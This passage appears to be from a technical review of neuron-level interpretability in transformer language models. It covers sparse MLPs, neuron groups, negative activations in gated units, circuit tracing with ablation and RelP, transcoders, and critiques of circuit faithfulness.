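In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) later trained five-layer models on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, and a top-k rule keeps only the eight largest activations on each token.

To score each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, another language model read passages that strongly activated the neuron, wrote a description, and then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of the new passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

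| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ordinary model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss as the sparse one | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Wider layers helped a little in giving each neuron a single meaning, and sparsity helped much more. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match an ordinary model's loss. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

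This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings because the test passages included weaker activations, although strong ones were still over-represented. But the score measures how well a description predicts the neuron's activity, so a description that lists two unrelated uses could in principle score highly. The comparison is also between whole models, so it does not show that the rarest neurons within a model are the clearest. Children's stories also contain far fewer features than general text, which makes it easier to give each feature its own neuron. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons capture mostly simple patterns of syntax and narrative.

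They then reversed the process, training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer. Each sparse neuron mapped mainly onto about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each of these drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One neuron in the smaller layer combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". They had deliberately given this layer an eighth as many neurons as the sparse one, so the experiment shows the effect of a shortage of neurons, but not how severe the shortage is in large language models.

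Sparse neurons that were often active together overlapped more in the smaller layer than those that rarely were. This is weak evidence against the usual account of superposition, in which sharing neurons should cause the least interference between features that rarely occur together. The researchers measured overlap by averaging the smaller layer's activity over the tokens that activate each sparse neuron, so two sparse neurons active on the same tokens will have similar averages whether or not they share neurons in the smaller layer.

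### Groups of specialised neurons

A single neuron may be too small a unit in which to look for meaning. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for specialised groups of neurons in T5 and in Switch Transformer, a similar mixture-of-experts model. They tested neurons on 576 narrow abilities. Of these, 529 required telling apart two senses of a word, 39 required recognising true statements about some relation, and 8 came from standard language tasks. For each ability, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well their activations predicted the right answer and took the top 1%.

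The best neurons for two abilities overlapped much more when the abilities were of the same type. But some neurons were among the best for both facts and tasks, so specialisation was only partial.

They then divided each layer into 16 groups and counted the groups that contained more of these top neurons than chance would predict. For Switch Transformer they used the model's existing experts as the groups, and for T5 they grouped neurons that tend to be active together.

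| Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| T5, neurons active together | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The T5 result is partly a product of the method, since neurons that are active on the same texts tend to predict the same things. Switch Transformer does not have this problem, because its groups were fixed before training.

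Adding noise to about 3% of T5's neuron groups, chosen for their usefulness on several tasks, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Once the noise covered more than 6% of the last four layers, adding it to whole groups did more damage than adding it to the same number of the best individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues infer that neurons in a group work together.

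During training, the groups' specialities settled after about 15% of the steps, and those of individual neurons after about 75%. A group can thus have a recognisable role while its members are still changing. Designers can also encourage such roles by making all tokens in a document share a pool of experts, as in the mixture-of-experts model described in *EMO* (2026). Its experts specialise in subjects more than in particular words.

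None of this establishes that a neuron has a single meaning. "Useful for judging facts" is a much looser description than "responds to the word *weather*", and it can apply to a group of neurons even if they are polysemantic.

### Negative values that carry grammar

All these tests treat a neuron as informative when its activation is high. That is reasonable with ReLU, but a model with SiLU or GELU could also use differences between negative values.

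Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether a rarely active neuron has a single meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons often give quite different values for similar inputs. The researchers then set only the negative gate pre-activations of these neurons to zero.

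The change harmed grammar most, making the models noticeably worse at preferring a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did little. The researchers had to change roughly 20% to 50% of each layer, depending on the model, to raise perplexity as much using the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, and that left grammar largely intact. But on eight other tests, from science questions to commonsense reasoning, Llama's errors rose by about 4 percentage points on average when they changed the 1%, and by about 11 when they changed the much larger bell-curve group.

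In Llama, the extra difficulty was with punctuation and function words, such as determiners and auxiliary verbs, rather than with nouns or main verbs. An analysis that counted these neurons as inactive whenever their activation was below zero would have missed this role. The results also make it hard to say how often such a neuron is active, since no threshold separates the activations that matter from those that do not.

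### Four combinations of signs

Gated neurons are even harder to assign a single meaning because both the gate and the second reading can be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations separately, using OLMo-7B and about 20 million tokens.

One neuron in the model's last layer shows why this helps. Its output vector raises the score of "again", while both of its reading vectors point away from "again".

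| Gate | Second reading | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Lowers | 67.7% | Next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Negative | Raises slightly | 17.3% | "Again" is often a likely next word |
| Positive | Positive | Raises | 15.0% together with the row below | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Positive | Lowers slightly | | No obvious pattern |

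The neuron's connection with "again" is clearest when both readings are negative. An ordinary list of strongest activations would never include these cases, because SiLU cannot fall below −0.28. If the second reading is −3, the neuron's value is at most about 0.8, but if the gate pre-activation and the second reading are both 3, the value is 8.6. Someone who looked only at the largest positive values would see "door" and "volcanoes" and might conclude that the neuron has no meaning.

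The researchers chose this one neuron because its output vector was easy to read, so it cannot show how common such cases are. It does show that a neuron can seem meaningless because of where one looks.

Gating can also make a neuron more selective. In their earlier study of 12 gated models, Gerstner and Schütze found that most neurons' two reading vectors are nearly at right angles, but in several examples both pointed partly towards the same concept, which they call double checking. If one vector is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), both readings are positive in only a quarter of the plane, while either reading alone is positive in half of it. The neuron can therefore respond strongly to a narrower set of inputs than a neuron with one reading vector.

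### Small values that add up

A small value can also have an effect without representing anything in particular. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, call a gate closed when its pre-activation is zero or negative. In ten gated models, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed on a given token. A closed gate still multiplies the second reading by a small negative number. For most neurons in the layers they studied, the output vector points roughly along the vector of the second reading, so a neuron with a closed gate subtracts a little of what it has just read.

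Across thousands of neurons, these subtractions weaken what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When the researchers set the closed gates to zero in one layer at a time, the weakening disappeared in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They then trained both models further while gradually removing the negative values. The models ended with losses 0.165 and 0.341 higher, or about 18% and 41% higher perplexity.

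Dam and Gopalakrishnan found little sign that the weakening corrects the previous layer's mistakes. Each layer weakened helpful and harmful parts of the previous layer's output almost equally, and it also weakened random directions, at a somewhat lower rate. In the grammar result, by contrast, negative values in a few neurons distinguished between similar inputs. The values are small and affect the model's predictions in both cases, but they seem to carry specific information about the text only in the grammar neurons.

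## Tracing a model's computation through its neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can still play a clear part in producing a particular answer. To explain why a model continues "The parents" with "are" and not "is", researchers look for a circuit, the small set of units that led to that choice and the connections between them.

### How removing units tests a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. Zero ablation sets each disabled unit to zero. Mean ablation sets each one to its average activation over many texts, which keeps the unit's usual contribution and removes only what is specific to the current text.

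The test needs a number for the model's answer. In the example, this could be m, the score the model gives "are" minus the score it gives "is". If m₀ is the value of m with every unit disabled, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit running − m₀) ÷ (m in the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit disabled − m₀) ÷ (m in the full model − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything disabled. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If disabling only the circuit gives 1.4, its completeness is 0.1. The circuit also has to be small, since the whole model would also get both perfect scores.

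### Why researchers turned away from neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe neurons as polysemantic and hard to interpret, and build circuits from the units of sparse autoencoders instead. Circuits made of neurons also seemed to need far more units. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. The transcoders imitated the model better than keeping only its most active neurons did.

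Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that these comparisons were unfair to neurons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing between singular and plural verbs in four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have". For each pattern, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested it on 40 other pairs.

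Earlier work usually treated each number in the MLP layer's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units' activations. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness.

A circuit made of hidden units can need fewer parts than one made of the numbers in the layer's output. Suppose one hidden unit is active only after plural subjects, and its output vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A circuit of hidden units needs only this unit, while a circuit of output numbers needs all four numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output vector has 4,096 numbers, and a single hidden unit can change all of them. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better than outputs because the model applies its activation function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages it to keep distinct information in distinct units. Nothing similar applies to the individual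 output numbers.

### A better way to assign credit

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits after this change. The remaining gap came from how the researchers chose the units. Disabling every neuron in turn would take too many runs, so they estimated each neuron's contribution from gradients. Integrated gradients, the usual method, scores a neuron as

score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its pair) × average gradient of m

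with the average taken as the activation moves from one value to the other. It needs several passes through the model, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP (relevance patching), which needs one pass to calculate the gradients:

1. Run the model normally, and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the sigmoid part of each SiLU.
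2. Treat these recorded numbers as constants when calculating gradients.
3. Halve the gradient wherever a gate multiplies a second reading.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations.

The second step matters because an ordinary gradient can give a badly wrong estimate of a contribution. When a gate's pre-activation is −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum and its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would therefore assign zero contribution to anything that feeds the gate, even though the gate's output is −0.28. With the sigmoid fixed at 0.22, the slope is also 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the full output of −0.28.

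The halving prevents double counting. If a gate of 3 multiplies a second reading of 4, the neuron's value is 12, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. RelP uses these approximations only to rank neurons, and it runs the faithfulness tests on the original model.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete on average over the four patterns, which closed the gap with SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position at which it matters, so the circuit contains at most 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. MLP activations were also competitive with SAE units in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

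Llama 3.1 uses SiLU in its gates and Gemma 2 uses GELU, so almost none of their neuron activations are exactly zero. Small neuron circuits evidently do not depend on exact zeros. But the direct comparison with SAEs covers only verb agreement, and its test sentences follow the same patterns as its training sentences, so it does not establish that neurons do as well as SAEs on every task.

The connections are also much harder to manage than the number of neurons suggests. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

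### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier Anthropic research had used transcoders to study this kind of question in another model and found separate steps for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

RelP picked out 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and selected 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the earlier transcoder groups. One of the "Texas" neurons is in the seventh of the model's 32 layers, while the "say Austin" neurons are in the last two, which fits the order of the reasoning.

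To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4 while the rest of the model ran normally. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Across 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

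This is good evidence that some neurons carry recognisable steps of the computation. It provides little evidence about the other 234 high-scoring neurons, which the researchers left out of the diagram. The group names are also imprecise. For example, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, according to its description.

Descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a circuit. Arora and colleagues used 10,000 addition problems to look for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the sum, and found at least one good match for every digit. As a check, they also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, which has no natural role in decimal addition, and found none. The description of one neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents.

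### Active neurons and neurons that matter

A circuit of 200 neurons explains one choice between two verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B, but it takes far more neurons to keep the model working across many tasks. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed the smallest activations, the model needed about 6,900 neurons per layer, or roughly 220,000 in total, to keep 99% of its accuracy.

A neuron can be very active without mattering to a circuit. If its activation is 5 on every sentence, mean ablation leaves it at 5 and has no effect, although setting it to zero might badly damage the output. Another neuron might be only weakly active, at 0.3 after plural subjects and −0.2 after singular ones, and still help determine the verb form. Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons from their traced circuits because these were active in every dataset and at many token positions, and did not seem to carry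 information specific to the task.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were strong but hardly varied between questions, so the model relied on these neurons even though they carried no detectable information about the particular city.

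Zero and mean ablation sometimes give more similar results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 between the accuracy losses from removing neuron circuits with each method. In Arora and colleagues' tests, activations gave the smallest circuits under both methods.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons per token 23 open models had to keep for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Small circuits for single answers are compatible with this growth, since each answer may depend on a different small part of the model.

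The same distinction may explain some of the disagreement with *Circuit Tracing*. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and they point out that the comparison in *Circuit Tracing* kept the neurons with the strongest activations.

### Transcoder units that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the comparison by activation strength on Gemma 3 4B and at first also found that neurons did worse than transcoders. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to those of the original model than transcoders did, although transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Part of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

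Many transcoder units were also near copies of neurons, with similar input and output vectors. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all transcoder activity. They were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting weights to see which units were not accidents of training. When each transcoder had about 32,000 units, 9,800 units appeared in both, and 7,600 of these matched a neuron. With a million units each, 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of these matched a neuron. Larger transcoders therefore find some stable units that are not copies of neurons, but these make up only about 1% of their units.

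Neurons do worse than transcoders in some respects. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching neuron and the best-matching transcoder unit, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder units and almost none of the neurons. Some transcoders also accounted for more of the model's computation than neurons did when only 10 to 100 units per token were active. Transcoders are still useful to researchers who need a unit for one exact phrase or who work mainly on early layers.

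### Training a model to have few connections

One can train a model to have few connections from the start, instead of searching for small circuits in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They limited activations only mildly, allowing one in four to be non-zero.

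A neuron with few connections can still be active on every token, but it reads from and writes to only a few places, so its effects are easier to follow.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained on/off switches to find the smallest circuit that still did the task well when everything outside it was fixed at its mean activation (mean ablation). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code about equally well.

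The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. One MLP neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

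Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the count. The complete model did fail on long lists, and this confirmed prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than the circuit's small size.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues attribute some of the training inefficiency to the large number of dead neurons, and they hope better reinitialisation can fix this.

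### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A critique from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main result and then questions what it means. In two of three tasks, connection-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, with a weaker and less consistent difference in the third. But the circuits often worked differently from the complete model:

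- **A nonsense task.** The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted "is" after male names and "when" after female names, with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the complete model, an attention head focused on the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
- **Changed roles.** One node was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit.
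- **Different behaviour on new sentences.** The search used only sentences about two people of opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the complete model was usually right.

The nonsense task is the most worrying result, because a method that finds a circuit for a task the model never learned can also find false circuits for tasks it has learned. Normalisation may be part of the cause. Disabling most nodes shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation step then scales up the few that remain. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger.

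The critique used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The critique's author thinks in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The results are therefore evidence against searching for the smallest circuit that does a task, but they do not show that training with few connections is a mistake. Gao and colleagues describe mean ablation as an imperfect test of faithfulness.

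### Whether neuron circuits have the same problem

RelP ranks neurons by their estimated effect in the complete model and does not tune the selection to make the circuit perform well. For a similar reason, the critique's author expects attribution-based circuits to be more faithful, but did not test this. A commenter on the critique suspects that recent work on neurons has the same problem, but had not checked either.

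The commenter is concerned that disabled units can cancel each other out. Suppose that four neurons add 6, 4, 3 and −3 to m, and that m₀ is zero. The full model has an m of 10. A circuit of only the first two neurons also gives 10, and disabling them leaves 3 − 3 = 0. The circuit therefore has perfect faithfulness and completeness, although it omits two neurons with substantial effects. Arora and colleagues' scores cannot rule this out. Their experiments on the Dallas question are less vulnerable, because the researchers changed a few neurons and left all the others running.

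A model can also have several circuits that produce the same prediction. Korznikov and colleagues found 20-neuron circuits in their small transformer, which has eight active neurons per layer. These circuits reproduced the model's predictions for 16 prompts, usually very accurately. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold for 11 of the prompts, but much of the probability remained for some of the others, which suggests that other neurons supported the same word.

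*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Yavuz, argues for studying a network's own neurons directly. Following an example by Cammarata (2026), Yavuz traced computation through the neurons of ordinary gated models. A large Qwen model answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. With 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", the main character.

Yavuz used smaller models and wrote similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

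| Model | Questions | Answer switched with all 12 neurons | Two separate subsets each enough | Smallest subset for *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 neurons |

Replacing 12 random neurons never switched an answer. But the full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 successful cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough on its own. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results. Substituting activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model in general.

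Factual recall seems to be even more redundant. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can often tell what they contribute even when no small group of them is necessary.
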